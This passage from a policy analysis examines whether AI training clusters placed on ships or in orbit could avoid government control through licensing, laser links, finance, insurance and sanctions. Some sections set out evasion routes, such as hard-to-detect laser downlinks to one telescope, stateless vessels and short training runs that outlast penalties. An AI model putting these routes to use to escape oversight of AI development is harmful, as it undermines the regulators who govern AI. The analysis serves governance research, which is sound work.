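The startup Swarm Technologies asked the FCC in 2017 for permission to fly four satellites, each about the size of a paperback book. The FCC refused that December because it doubted that radar could track objects so small, which would make collisions harder to avoid. Swarm launched them anyway, on an Indian government rocket in January 2018. The launch didn't need a license from the FAA, because it neither took place in the United States nor was carried out by an American company.

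The FCC could not bring the satellites back. That December, Swarm settled for $900,000, about the price of 30 H100s, and agreed to notify the FCC before future launches. The FCC licensed a network of 150 Swarm satellites the next year, and SpaceX bought the company in 2021.

Swarm settled because it wanted to do business in the United States, and the FCC could have refused it the license it needed. An operator that needed its satellites for only one training run would have less to lose. It would also have far more hardware to hide, since Swarm's four satellites together weighed less than two kilograms and a 100,000-chip cluster would weigh thousands of tonnes. After the case, the FCC warned launch companies and the brokers who book space on rockets to check their customers' licenses. Anyone selling dozens of launches to an unlicensed American operator would know that it had no license.

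### ITU filings and lenient states

Companies cannot apply to the ITU directly, so a government sends it the planned frequencies, orbits and signal strengths. The ITU publishes these so other governments can look for conflicts with their own systems, but it does not assess what the satellites are for. The governments then work out technical solutions to any conflicts, and earlier filers generally have priority. Once the satellites are in use, the ITU records their frequencies in a master register, which entitles them to protection from interference by later users.

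The ITU requires operators of a large constellation to have the first satellite in orbit within seven years, 10% of the constellation within nine, half within twelve and all of it within fourteen. These deadlines are meant to stop governments from reserving frequencies for satellites that never fly. The FCC gave Starmind the same intervals. It had been stricter with Amazon, which had six years to launch half its network and nine to finish.

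An operator can choose which government files for it. In 1988 Tonga began claiming 16 positions in geostationary orbit, far more than it could use. After protests from Intelsat, then an international organization that ran communications satellites, Tonga settled for six and rented them to foreign companies. In 2021 Rwanda filed for more than 300,000 satellites, and E-Space, a startup founded by the American entrepreneur Greg Wyler, planned to use the filing. In 2023 SpaceX filed through Tonga for nearly 30,000 satellites.

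Filing through a small state such as Tonga removes one government from the process, but the operator still needs the launching state's approval. The small state may charge less than the United States, ask fewer questions and have no objection to an AI cluster, but its filing covers only the frequencies. New Zealand, where E-Space launched its first three test satellites, requires its own permit for every payload and can refuse one on national interest grounds. A foreign operator that launches from Florida must pass the FAA's payload review, and a foreign-licensed satellite needs the FCC's permission to communicate with antennas in the United States.

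Foreign governments have even less say over Starmind than over an operator that depended on radio. *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly* (Boucher, 2026) reports that the first satellites will fly just below Canadian ones. Canada can raise radio interference through the ITU, but the ITU does not manage collision risks. Gregory Radisic, a space lawyer quoted by Newsweek, argues that decisions with global consequences "should not be made through domestic licensing alone" and may need new international rules.

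### Ground stations and landing rights

A satellite operator that wants antennas or radio customers in another country needs that country's permission, known as landing rights. In 2021, India warned people not to subscribe to SpaceX's Starlink internet service because it had no license, and SpaceX refunded their orders. The conditions for permission can go well beyond preventing radio interference. When India granted Starlink a telecom license in June 2025, its security rules included keeping Indian users' data in the country.

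Some governments also control how operators use their ground stations. Norway hosts a large group of antennas on the Arctic islands of Svalbard. Satellites in near-polar orbits, including dawn-dusk orbits, come within range almost every time they circle the Earth. A 1920 treaty forbids using the islands for warlike purposes, so Norway's communications regulator checks which satellites the stations serve. A government could add a similar condition on AI training to its permits. It would then need to verify what the satellites were computing, which is much harder than identifying them.

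An orbital data center can operate without most landing rights. A customer in Mumbai could send a request over the ordinary internet to a ground station in Texas, which would pass it to the satellites and return the answer, so the operator would need no antenna or terminal in India. India could still block the service or act against the operator's local business, as it could with a data center in Texas.

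Starlink, for example, has ignored landing rights in Iran. Iran never licensed the service, but people have smuggled in terminals since the protests of 2022, when the US government eased its sanctions to help Iranians get online. Iran complained to the ITU, whose Radio Regulations Board found in 2023 that the service broke the rules because Iran had not authorized it. The board asked the United States to have the terminals in Iran switched off, and asked the same of Norway, which had filed some of Starlink's frequencies.

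Starlink terminals kept working in Iran. The ITU cannot fine a company or disconnect a satellite, and the US government wanted the service to continue. Iran could act only on its own territory. It made using Starlink a crime in 2025, and in January 2026, during a nationwide internet shutdown, it jammed the signals, which disrupted the service in many places but did not end it.

Iran could not stop a foreign satellite service that it considered illegal, which supports part of Sharma's concern about orbital AI. However, SpaceX had the backing of the US government, so the case does not show that the company could have defied an order from that government. The US could have ended the service in Iran by threatening SpaceX's American licenses.

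### Links that need no spectrum license

The ITU's rules define radio waves as those with frequencies below 3,000 gigahertz. The lasers that satellites commonly use have a wavelength of about 1,550 nanometers, which corresponds to

300,000,000 m/s ÷ 0.00000155 m ≈ 194,000 gigahertz

Optical links use frequencies about 65 times the upper limit of the regulated radio spectrum, so neither the ITU nor the FCC requires a spectrum license for them. Governments considered procedures for such links at the ITU's 2012 radio conference and decided to leave the rules unchanged. Regulators license radio to prevent interference, but laser beams are so narrow that they rarely interfere with each other.

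For Starmind, the gap is narrower than it looks, because SpaceX plans to send Starmind's data by laser to its Starlink satellites, which exchange it with the ground by radio. The FCC licenses those radio links, and other countries license the Starlink antennas on their territory. SpaceX also has a large internet business that depends on the FCC's goodwill.

An operator without a radio network could send its data straight to a telescope on the ground. In 2023 a small NASA satellite used a laser to send more than four terabytes to a station in California in about five minutes, at up to 200 gigabits per second. At that speed, the 810 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 405B would come down in

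810 × 8 ÷ 200 ≈ 32 seconds

Clouds block lasers, so a company serving customers all day would need telescopes in several places with different weather. A company that only wanted to retrieve a trained model could use a single telescope in a cooperative country and wait for a clear night. Other governments would struggle to detect the transmission, because the beam might be only tens of meters wide at the ground.

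Doing without radio would be risky, because a satellite must point its laser very precisely and loses the link if it starts to tumble. A radio signal spreads widely enough to reach a tumbling satellite and help it recover. SpaceX kept radio on Starmind for this kind of emergency. If the FCC withdrew the license, the satellites could go on computing and exchanging data by laser, but SpaceX would gradually lose those it could no longer rescue. These losses would be serious over years but might make little difference to a 29-day training run.

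An American satellite with no radio would not need an FCC license, so the FCC's debris rules and reporting duties would not apply to it. Passing data through another country's satellites could also weaken supervision. In its July overhaul, the FCC asked for comments on links between US-licensed and foreign-licensed satellites, so its rules on those links may still change.

The operator would still need a rocket, a place for the telescope and staff to run the cluster. The launching state has the strongest position because it can refuse a launch while the chips are still on the ground, and it can stop a project after the first few launches. The country hosting the telescope can close it, but this works only if the operator has no other telescope. The operator's home state can order the staff to stop the training, whichever kind of link they use. Without the spectrum license, governments would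 lose some information and a slow way of disabling satellites, but the FCC was not using that license to control AI.

Congress could create a license that covers computing in orbit. It already requires private companies to get a license from the Commerce Department to photograph Earth from orbit, and the government can order some licensees to stop photographing an area for national security reasons. Trump's August 2025 order on launches also told the department to propose a way of authorizing space activities that existing rules do not clearly cover, which would seem to include operating a cluster that communicates only by laser.

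## Capital, insurance and sanctions

The operator of a cluster at sea or in orbit needs someone to pay for the hardware, and usually an insurer and a bank. Like licensing officials, these companies can stop the project by refusing to take part. Most of them do business in the countries whose rules the operator wants to avoid, and governments can use sanctions to make them refuse.

### What the cluster would cost

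At Forethought's figure of $25.6 billion per gigawatt, the computing hardware for a 150-megawatt cluster would cost

$25.6 billion × 0.15 = $3.84 billion

The estimate is consistent with the price of H100s, although it does not specify a chip generation. At $30,000 each, 100,000 H100s cost $3 billion, which leaves $840 million for the rest of the servers and the network.

Other estimates add buildings, power equipment and cooling. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion is for hardware. The research firm Bernstein estimated $35 billion per gigawatt for data centers using Nvidia's GB200 generation, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Nvidia's own estimate was $50 billion to $60 billion, but Bernstein thinks that range is based on later chips. The server maker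 Foxconn expects data centers using Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation to cost up to $47 billion per gigawatt, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*.

| Estimate | Chip generation | Per gigawatt | For 150 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, hardware only | not specified | $25.6 billion | $3.8 billion |
| Bernstein | GB200 | $35 billion | $5.3 billion |
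| Epoch AI | not specified | $44 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Foxconn | Vera Rubin | up to $47 billion | up to $7.1 billion |
| Nvidia | probably later than GB200 | $50–60 billion | $7.5–9 billion |

The newer chips do more computing per watt, so an operator who only wanted to match 100,000 H100s would need less than 150 megawatts. About 40,000 B300s, drawing about 80 megawatts, would be enough. FutureSearch cites a report that the startup Thinking Machines Lab ordered 5,000 B300s for $471.7 million in May 2026. At that price, 40,000 would cost $3.8 billion, so the hardware would cost close to $4 billion with either generation.

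The extra cost of working at sea is less certain. Teague and colleagues think that laying cables, preparing the seabed and lowering capsules are probably the largest added expense of an undersea site, but they don't estimate it. A ship avoids most of that work but needs a hull and its own power plant, which costs about $750 million for 150 megawatts. A new tanker for liquefied natural gas, one of the most expensive cargo ships, costs around $250 million. MOL says that converting a used ship takes about a year and could make a floating data center cheaper to build than one on land, according to Marine Technology News' *MOL, Hitachi to Develop Floating Data Centers from Used Ships*. But MOL has a commercial interest in the idea, and its ships would sit in ports or rivers, not on the high seas. A reasonable guess is that a cluster on a self-powered ship on the high seas would cost about $5 billion,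 compared with $7 billion to $24 billion for the same cluster in orbit.

A developer on land can avoid most of this outlay by renting. An earlier version of Epoch AI's cost model, based on H100 servers, puts the full cost of owning and running a data center at $10.8 million per megawatt per year. For 150 megawatts over a 29-day training run, that is

$10.8 million × 150 × 29 ÷ 365 = $129 million

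A cloud company could make a profit by charging somewhat more than this. An offshore operator would need about $5 billion up front, nearly 40 times as much, and could recover the difference only by using the cluster for years or reselling the chips.

### How companies pay for clusters in 2026

The largest cloud companies pay for much of their hardware out of profits. Together they planned to invest $725 billion in 2026 (Smalera, 2026, *$725B in capex. The math behind the datacenter buildout*). They also sell bonds, which investors buy because the companies earn a lot from other businesses.

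Younger companies borrow against their chips. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, borrowed $2.3 billion against its H100s in 2023, and lenders have since made many larger loans of this kind. By May 2026 CoreWeave owed $25 billion at 11% interest, Smalera reports.

Chip suppliers help finance their own customers. In 2025 Nvidia reportedly agreed to invest up to $2 billion in a company that would buy Nvidia chips and lease them to xAI.

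Long contracts make these loans possible. Smalera reports that Anthropic agreed to pay xAI $1.25 billion a month for computing, and a lender can treat such a contract as a source of repayment. Meta's lease on its Hyperion site in Louisiana serves a similar purpose. A separate company owns the site and raised about $27 billion, mostly from bond investors, who rely on Meta's rent. Floating data centers do not yet have contracts like these. Samsung Heavy Industries has a letter of intent with OpenAI, but as of mid-2026 it had no signed customer contract for a specific project, according to Tom's Hardware.

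The yearly payment on a loan depends on the interest rate, r, and the number of years, n:

yearly payment = loan × r(1 + r)ⁿ ÷ ((1 + r)ⁿ − 1)

At CoreWeave's 11% interest rate, repaying $3.84 billion over five years would take about $1.04 billion a year. A lender who feared that a navy might seize the cluster would want the money back sooner. Repaying the loan in two years would take about $2.24 billion a year, and the operator would need a customer willing to pay at least that much for computing on a ship despite the risk of losing the service.

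### Why lenders want a court nearby

A loan secured on chips gives the lender a right to take them if the borrower stops paying. On land, the lender records its claim in a public register, and a court can order the data center to hand over the servers if the borrower defaults. On a stateless barge, the lender would have no court to issue such an order and no police to enforce it.

A registered ship is much better security for a loan. Its flag state keeps a register of mortgages, and courts in most ports will arrest a ship for unpaid debts, though the owner can still sail it away. In January 2022, the cruise company Genting Hong Kong was collapsing after a default that affected $2.78 billion of its debt (Fortune, 2022). A US court ordered the arrest of one of its ships, the *Crystal Symphony*, over unpaid fuel bills. The ship was due in Miami but went to the Bahamas instead. Creditors had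 it arrested there about two weeks later, and a new owner bought it that summer. The detour gained the company little because courts in the Bahamas also enforce maritime debts. A lender would worry that a data center ship could stay away from such ports for longer.

A lender can't physically repossess a satellite, but it can take over the company that controls it. Even then, the satellites may be worth little without customers. The satellite phone company Iridium spent about $5 billion on its network and went bankrupt in 1999, and its buyers paid $25 million for the assets. Lenders to an orbital data center would therefore depend on its contracts or on a parent company with other income, and a government can reach either more easily than it can reach the satellites.

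### What insurers require

Shipowners usually buy two kinds of insurance. Hull insurance covers damage to the ship itself. Protection and indemnity (P&I) insurance covers the owner's liability to others, such as for crew injuries, oil spills and wreck removal. The twelve mutual insurers in the International Group of P&I Clubs cover about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage.

Lenders require hull insurance, and governments require liability cover. Under international conventions, larger ships must carry certificates showing that they can pay for fuel spills and wreck removal, and a port can detain a ship that has none. Insurers want a valid flag and a classification society's confirmation that the ship is sound, and they generally exclude business that would break sanctions. A data center ship would also be an unusually large risk, because its chips alone would be worth nearly twice as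 much as one of the biggest cruise ships, which cost about $2 billion each.

A US launch license requires enough liability insurance to cover the damage the launch could plausibly do to others, up to $500 million, but insuring the satellites themselves is optional. Owners of a single expensive satellite usually insure it, and insurers examine the design, the test results and the rocket's record before setting a price. SpaceX doesn't insure its Starlink satellites, because it can afford to lose a few and launch more. The operator of an orbital data center made of many small satellites could also leave them uninsured.

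### The *Satoshi*

Chad Elwartowski, who lived in the Phuket cabin, was also involved in the clearest case of insurers stopping a seastead. In October 2020 he bought the *Pacific Dawn*, a 245-meter cruise ship, with Grant Romundt and Rüdiger Koch. They renamed it the *Satoshi* and, according to The Guardian Weekly's *Cruise control*, planned to moor it permanently off Panama as the center of a community that would trade only in cryptocurrency.

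Their company, Ocean Builders, hired a ship management firm and put the *Satoshi* through a drydock inspection for its classification society, according to Cruise Industry News' *Crypto Cruise Ship Project Dead; Ship Sold for Scrap* (2020). The company had 37 crew members, according to The Seasteading Institute's *How the Grinch Stole the Cruise Ship*. Cruise Fever reported that it was already selling and leasing cabins.

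The owners easily insured the voyage from the Mediterranean to Panama, but no P&I insurer would cover a cruise ship that stayed in one place as a residence. According to eBlue Economy's *Bitcoiner Cruise Ship Satoshi Heads To Indian Scrapyards*, this ended the project because without insurance the ship could not have a crew, and it would then lose its flag. In December 2020, while the *Satoshi* was crossing the Atlantic, Ocean Builders announced that the ship would go to a scrapyard in India. The sale for scrap evidently fell through, because Futurism later found the ship under new ownership with another name.

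Romundt blamed "archaic" insurance companies. Futurism also mentions expired certificates, which may have been part of the problem. Neither account suggests that a government told the insurers to refuse cover. The insurers had no experience of pricing cover for a cruise ship with the *Satoshi*'s purpose.

A well-run data center ship would have a better chance of getting insurance. Insurers already cover floating gas plants and oil production vessels that stay in one place for years. An established company could support its application with a classification society's approval, which ABS is considering for Samsung's 50-megawatt design. An operator who refused inspections or had no valid flag would probably do as badly as Ocean Builders.

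### How sanctions reach people offshore

The US government usually imposes sanctions by putting a person, company or ship on a list. Americans may not deal with anyone on the list, and banks must freeze any listed party's property that they hold. Before creating a sanctions program, the president has to declare a national emergency over a foreign threat. No sanctions program covers unregulated AI training, but the president could create one by executive order within days.

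These lists take effect abroad through dollar payments. When two foreign banks settle a payment in dollars, the money usually passes through a bank in the United States, which must block it if either party is listed. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay almost $9 billion for moving dollars on behalf of clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba. An offshore operator could take payment in cryptocurrency, but its chip supplier and shipyard would probably want to be paid through a bank.

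Hiding behind a company is also risky, because the US rules cover any company that listed people own at least half of. The superyacht *Amadea* was registered in the Cayman Islands through shell companies. Fijian authorities seized it in 2022 at the US government's request, after US investigators traced it to Suleiman Kerimov, a listed Russian billionaire.

Secondary sanctions are threats to penalize foreigners who deal with a sanctioned person or company. In December 2023 President Biden threatened to cut foreign banks off from the American financial system if they handled payments for Russia's arms industry. Many Chinese and Turkish banks then delayed or refused payments from Russia, even for ordinary goods. The same threat could make a Singaporean repair company or an Indian customer abandon an offshore AI developer.

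Governments can also arrest staff when they travel. In December 2018 Canadian police arrested Huawei's chief financial officer, Meng Wanzhou, at Vancouver airport. US prosecutors accused Meng of misleading a bank about Huawei's business in Iran. China detained two Canadians a few days later, and all three went home in September 2021. Engineers working on an offshore cluster would face the same risk of arrest, but few could expect a powerful state to bargain for their release.

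US sanctions made Aeza Group, a company in St. Petersburg that rents out servers, harder to do business with but could not switch off its servers in Russia. In July 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned Aeza for hosting ransomware and data-theft gangs, along with four of its leaders, a British front company and a cryptocurrency address. Within weeks Aeza was moving its internet addresses to another British company, Hypercore. The Treasury sanctioned Hypercore that November, along with companies in Serbia and Uzbekistan that it accused of helping. Unlike an AI developer, Aeza could use ordinary servers, which are easy to replace.

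### The shadow fleet

Russia's shadow fleet is the best evidence that a business at sea can survive sanctions. The fleet consists mostly of old tankers with obscure owners and doubtful flags or insurance. Russia came to rely on them after 2022, when Western governments barred their companies from shipping or insuring Russian oil sold above a price cap.

Britain has listed 655 of the ships and the EU 677, with much overlap, and experts believe hundreds more are sailing, according to EU Insider's *Europe Agrees to Board More Shadow-Fleet Tankers*. The lists grew quickly, with the United States adding 183 vessels on a single day in January 2025. Yet sanctioned tankers still carried 69% of Russia's seaborne crude exports in October 2026, according to figures reported in *UK-Seized Shadow Fleet Tanker Still Laden With Russian Oil* (Schuler, 2026).

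The listings had some effect. According to British government figures cited by Schuler, about 200 ships have stopped trading or had to anchor, and tankers on the British list loaded 28% less oil in the following year. This hurt Russia, but most of the trade continued.

Governments have therefore begun to board the ships. French forces boarded the *Boracay* in September 2025 and released it within days. British marines seized the *Smyrtos* in the English Channel in June 2026, and it was still anchored off the English coast in December with 113,000 tonnes of crude aboard. EU Insider counts more than a dozen seizures in 2026. On December 4, France, Britain and more than 20 partner countries agreed to board more ships, according to gCaptain's *More Than 20 Nations Agree to Step Up Boardings* (2026), but the agreement creates no new legal powers.

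EU forces who boarded the tanker *Midag* found on November 13 that it was using a false flag but let it continue, according to The Insider's *EU forces board Russian “shadow fleet” tanker* (2026). Tracking data had shown the flag of Zimbabwe, according to Cook's *EU Sends Warning To Russia As It Boards ‘Shadow Fleet’ Tanker*. On December 1, Spanish sailors on an EU mission boarded the *Soufia 1* in the Arabian Sea, confirmed that it was stateless, and released it too. gCaptain's *EU Releases Stateless Shadow Fleet Tanker Following Landmark Indian Ocean Boarding* (2026) explains that the right to board a stateless ship does not automatically include a right to seize it for breaking sanctions. The International Maritime Organization has identified 587 ships with false flags, so such cases are common.

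Some owners are now registering their tankers in Russia. EU Insider calls these ships far harder targets, because stopping one could mean a confrontation with the Russian navy, which escorts some of them. But the Russian flag did not protect the *Marinera*, a tanker already under sanctions, which US forces seized in January 2026 after it had switched to that flag while fleeing the US Coast Guard.

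### What carries over to AI chips

A data center ship could benefit from the same legal gap as the *Soufia 1*. If a European navy boarded it only to check its papers, training could continue throughout the visit. To stop the training, the boarding state would need a domestic law allowing it to seize the ship or order a shutdown, and a government willing to use that law.

The economics are less favorable for a cluster at sea than for Russia's oil tankers. The cargo of the *Smyrtos* was worth about £30 million, or roughly $40 million, while a $3.84 billion cluster is worth nearly 100 times as much. Russia can lose a dozen old tankers in a year and keep exporting, but an operator with one ship would lose the whole cluster in one seizure. Dividing the chips among ten ships would limit each loss to about $400 million, but the links between ships would be slower.

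Tankers are also easier to staff and repair than a training cluster. The *Soufia 1* had a crew of 24, and thousands of sailors and repair yards around the world can keep such a ship working. A cluster needs engineers with much scarcer skills, who can usually earn high salaries without risking arrest, and its replacement chips would have to come from smugglers or a supplier willing to ignore US export controls. Like a cutoff of fuel or parts, these shortages would matter over years but hardly affect a 29-day run, especially if the operator had paid the staff in advance. Sanctions also cannot recall a finished model once someone has copied it.

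The fleet also has a powerful sponsor in Russia, which supplies the oil and sometimes a flag and a naval escort. Large countries such as India and China buy the cargoes. A state that wanted an offshore AI cluster could protect it in similar ways, but the cluster would then be under that state's control rather than outside every state's jurisdiction.

### Operators who need no lender

$5 billion is a small sum for the richest companies. The big cloud companies together spend $725 billion a year, which is more than $5 billion every three days. Forethought argues that SpaceX in particular has reason to build orbital data centers even at an initial loss, because it could secure the market before rivals have comparable rockets. The richest companies can also do without hull or satellite insurance. But a government could punish them through their business on land, which is worth far more than the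 cluster.

A startup would find the money harder to raise. Thinking Machines Lab's first funding round was among the largest ever for a new company, but the $2 billion it raised would cover only about half the price of the hardware. FutureSearch reports that the company's attempt to raise much more had stalled by early 2026.

A few hundred individuals have more than $5 billion, though most hold it in company shares that courts or sanctions can freeze. A billionaire who sold the shares quietly and paid for everything before anyone objected would be harder to stop. Such a person would have no lender and could go without hull insurance, but would still need liability insurance to use most ports. The purchase would also be conspicuous, since few private buyers order $4 billion of AI hardware.

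## Whether orbital computing strengthens the states that can launch

The main reason to think that orbital computing would strengthen states, or at least the United States and China, is that only those two launch hundreds of tonnes into orbit each year. A developer can order a ship, by contrast, from yards in many countries. Every satellite needs a rocket and the approval of the government that licenses the launch, and the state of registry keeps jurisdiction over the satellite in orbit. An operator can look for a lenient registry, as shipowners do, but it will still have very few rockets to choose from.

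### Launches and mass to orbit

BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches* counts 325 orbital launches in 2025, including failures. American companies carried out 193 of them, Chinese organizations 93, and Russia 17. No other country reached ten. For a data center, the mass launched matters more than the number of launches, and SpaceX carries most of it.

| Period | All launches | US | China | SpaceX | Total mass | SpaceX's mass | SpaceX's share |
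|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 325 | 193 | 93 | 165 | 2,712 t | 2,225 t | 82% |
| January–March 2026 | 72 | 47 | 18 | 40 | 647 t | 556 t | 86% |
| April–June 2026 | 81 | 47 | 26 | 37 | 733 t | 491 t | 67% |

The 2026 totals come from BryceTech's *Bryce Briefing 2026 Q1* (2026) and *Global Orbital Space Launches* (2026). SpaceX's first-quarter figures come from its prospectus, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). SpaceX's share of the total fell sharply in the second quarter, but one quarter is too short to show a trend.

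An orbital cluster of 100,000 H100s would weigh about 3,300 tonnes by Bain's figures or 6,150 by Forethought's. At its 2025 rate, SpaceX would need 1.5 to 3 years to launch the cluster, if it launched nothing else. All other launchers together carried 487 tonnes that year, so they would need 7 to 13 years. By a separate count in Aviation Week's *SpaceOps* (2026), China put 338 tonnes of its own payloads in orbit. At that rate, launching the cluster would take 10 to 18 years.

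Starship could shorten SpaceX's time to months. Forethought estimates that the nearest competitors are three to five years behind. It considers China's closest equivalent, the Long March 9, unlikely to fly before 2030 to 2033. Blue Origin's New Glenn carries 45 tonnes, less than a third of Starship's planned load, and the company has shelved its work on reusing the upper stage.

### SpaceX's combined position

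SpaceX had about 9,600 Starlink satellites in orbit in March 2026, roughly two-thirds of all active satellites. It became an AI developer on February 2, when it acquired xAI, the maker of the Grok models. AI accounted for $12.7 billion of the $20.7 billion it invested in 2025. SpaceX expects to begin launching AI computing satellites as early as 2028, though it concedes that they will not be "economically compelling" at scale until it can fully reuse Starship.

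Any other developer that wanted a large cluster in orbit this decade would probably have to buy launches from SpaceX, a competitor. SpaceX does sell to rivals, and has a contract to supply Anthropic with computing on the ground. But launches may be scarcer than ground computing. According to Basenor's *SpaceX S-1 Filing*, a vendor's blog post, SpaceX warns in its prospectus that it "may prioritize our own launch payloads" over outside customers and further US government contracts.

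The prospectus also mentions Terafab, a chipmaking initiative that aims in the long term to produce a terawatt of computing hardware a year. If Terafab succeeded, SpaceX would depend less on Nvidia, but Terafab would still need ASML's machines to make the most advanced chips.

This concentration simplifies regulation in one respect, because an order to SpaceX would cover the rocket, the satellites, the laser network and the AI model. It also gives unusual power to Elon Musk, who holds shares with ten votes each and can decide any matter that requires shareholder approval. *In space, everyone can hear you stream* (LaRivee and Petit, 2026) reports that Gulf investors bought an estimated $15 billion to $17 billion of the shares SpaceX sold to the public, but those shares carry only one vote each.

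### China's programs and who directs them

China has several orbital computing projects, and no single agency runs them all. The State Administration of Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense (SASTIND), which oversees the defense industry, is leading a feasibility study for a national constellation, according to *China starts feasibility study for space-based intelligent computing constellation* (2026). The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, SASTIND's parent body, has a Space Computing Working Committee that brings companies and research institutes together. More than 100 organizations have applied to join, according to SpaceNews' *China builds institutional framework for space computing push*.

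| Project | Who leads it | State support | Progress and plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| National constellation | SASTIND | run by the state | feasibility study |
| Three-Body | ADAspace, a private company, and Zhejiang Lab | provincial and city governments | 12 satellites, 2,800 planned by 2035 |
| Tiansuan | Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications | state university | 16 satellites, experimental service |
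| Orbital Chenguang | a Beijing startup | $8.4 billion in credit from state-linked banks | one test satellite |

ADAspace wants 1,000 satellites working by 2030, according to Xinhua's *Across China* (2026). Xinhua's *China's space-based computing cloud starts regular in-orbit services* (2026) reports that the Tiansuan network began regular service this summer and has had more than 100 users. Semafor's *China bets on data centers in space* (2026) describes Orbital Chenguang's credit as part of a strategy to put state money into private industry. At the city level, Zhang and Li's *Beijing launches space computing innovation center, first in nation* (2026) reports that Beijing's economy and technology bureau approved an innovation center that a local company runs with an industry alliance.

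These projects are still tiny. The Three-Body and Tiansuan networks have 28 satellites between them, while a cluster of 100,000 H100s would take about 1,250 much larger ones. Xin (2026) explains in *China targets new space-based computing network to process data born in orbit* that China hopes to process data where satellites collect it, while SpaceX wants to get around the limits on data centers on Earth. The difference is partly one of emphasis, since Chinese officials also mention shortages of land and energy.

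China's larger plans may be delayed. It filed with the ITU for about 200,000 satellites around the start of 2026, according to CGTN (2026), but MERICS's *Orbital geopolitics* reports that its two big state-led internet constellations, Guowang and Qianfan, are behind schedule.

### Washington's hold and Beijing's

A Chinese operator depends on the state for permits, launch sites and usually credit. Even private rocket companies need SASTIND's approval. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *The Final Frontier* (2025) calls the sector a "state-orchestrated startup ecosystem" and says private firms are hard to distinguish from state-owned ones. Beijing has also shown it will act against a powerful company. In November 2020, regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group's share sale, which would have been the largest in history, two days before trading was due to begin.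 Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticized them.

Beijing is weaker at coordination. Several cities are backing competing projects, and Aviation Week counted 25 types of rocket flown by ten Chinese organizations in 2025. A local government might well overlook a breach of national rules by a company it had paid to attract, though no such case involving orbital computing is publicly known.

The US government relies more on law. SpaceX tells investors that its orbital computing plans depend on launch licenses, spectrum authorizations and debris approvals, and that delays could seriously harm the business. The government can withhold these permissions, as it did when it grounded Starship in early 2025. But SpaceX can challenge an order in court or lobby Congress against it, at much less risk than a Chinese company would face.

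The US government is also a major customer, though its share of SpaceX's business is shrinking. According to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026), federal agencies provided a fifth of SpaceX's 2025 revenue of $18.7 billion, or about $3.7 billion. Anthropic's contract is worth $15 billion a year, about four times as much.

### When a government depends on the company

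The US government needs SpaceX too. Washington Technology reports that in 2025 the company launched 11 of the 12 medium and heavy missions in the main national security launch program and all five US cargo and crew missions to the International Space Station.

This dependence became public on June 5, 2025, during a quarrel between Trump and Musk. Trump suggested canceling Musk's government contracts, and Musk replied that SpaceX would begin retiring its Dragon spacecraft, then the only American vehicle carrying astronauts to the station. He withdrew the threat within hours. Officials then reviewed SpaceX's contracts for possible cuts and, according to The Wall Street Journal, concluded that they could not cancel most of them.

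Ukraine's army had a similar experience in 2022, when it relied on Starlink for communications. Musk refused a request to extend coverage to Crimea for a drone attack on Russia's fleet. The Pentagon later signed its own contract for Starlink service in Ukraine, which gave it more say over how the service worked there.

In both cases the government wanted something from SpaceX that it could not quickly get elsewhere. An order to halt a training run in orbit would be different, because the government could enforce it without losing any launches. Dependence on SpaceX would mainly weaken the threat behind the order, because the harshest penalty for refusing, grounding the company's rockets, would also ground the government's own satellites. Officials could still use smaller penalties that would not interrupt launches, such as fines or the prosecution of managers. LaRivee and Petit want Congress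 to examine whether SpaceX is becoming a "defense-critical monopoly". Paying for a second heavy rocket would probably strengthen the government's bargaining position more than such a review.

### Rival launch powers and a common rule

Even if Washington and Beijing can control their own operators, they may choose not to. Each may see a limit on orbital training as a handicap if the other does not adopt it. MERICS describes Chinese concern about "orbital containment" by the United States and about Starlink's military uses. These concerns make it harder for Beijing to accept American inspectors at its launch sites or limits on its constellations.

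The small number of launch powers could make an agreement easier to negotiate. An agreement between two governments could cover nearly all the mass now launched into orbit, while one on land-based data centers would need dozens of host countries. But either government could block a common rule, and the rest of the world would have no other launcher of similar size.

Lenient registries could undermine a common rule too. Project DISCO, a technology industry group's policy site, proposes that US rules prevent flags of convenience in space and, where practical, hold space operators to the same rules as ground operators. The United States could enforce such rules at its own launch sites without waiting for a treaty.

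### Countries that cannot launch

For most countries, the concern is that services their citizens use will run on hardware that other governments control. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Ali on Mega-Constellations and Orbital Data Centres*, 2026), Muhammad Rabeet Ali points out that one private company owns most active satellites, launches them from one country and serves customers in many others. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) calls the legal status of data centers in space a "grey zone" and mentions proposals for a "digital flag state", by analogy with ships. Such a rule would settle which law applies to the data, but if that were the law of the state of registry, the rule would usually favor the states that can launch.

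Countries that now host data centers for foreign companies have the most to lose. Richardson and colleagues estimate that American companies' data centers abroad hold about 22% of the world's computing capacity. The US government shares authority over these data centers with the host governments. If American companies put future capacity in orbit instead of in Malaysia, the US government would keep its authority, but Malaysia would have none over the hardware. A country that hosts no AI chips today would lose much less because it already depends on data centers elsewhere.

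The Space Review's *Space race or space divide* argues that buying computing from orbit would leave poorer countries dependent on a supplier that a powerful state can cut off. It cites this year's war with Iran, when US pressure led commercial satellite companies to stop selling images of the region. It also warns that large constellations will crowd low orbits before poorer countries can launch their own satellites, and calls for a moratorium until an international framework exists.

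The usual reply is that a government still controls the terminals, customers and payments on its territory. Brazil used this kind of control against Starlink in 2024. In August its Supreme Court ordered internet providers to block X, the social network Musk owns. The court had also frozen Starlink's Brazilian bank accounts to cover fines that X owed. Starlink, which had about 250,000 customers in the country, at first refused to block X. With its license and its money in Brazilian banks at risk, it gave in within days.

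These methods would work less well against an orbital data center whose operator had no local license or bank account, although Brazil could still block the service and payments to it. A country with a large market can usually make an operator comply this way, but an operator may leave a small market instead. The reply also doesn't address the worry, raised in The Space Review, about being cut off, because a country that controls access to its customers can still lose its supply of compute. However, a country that rents American servers on land runs the same risk.

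### Attacks on orbital data centers

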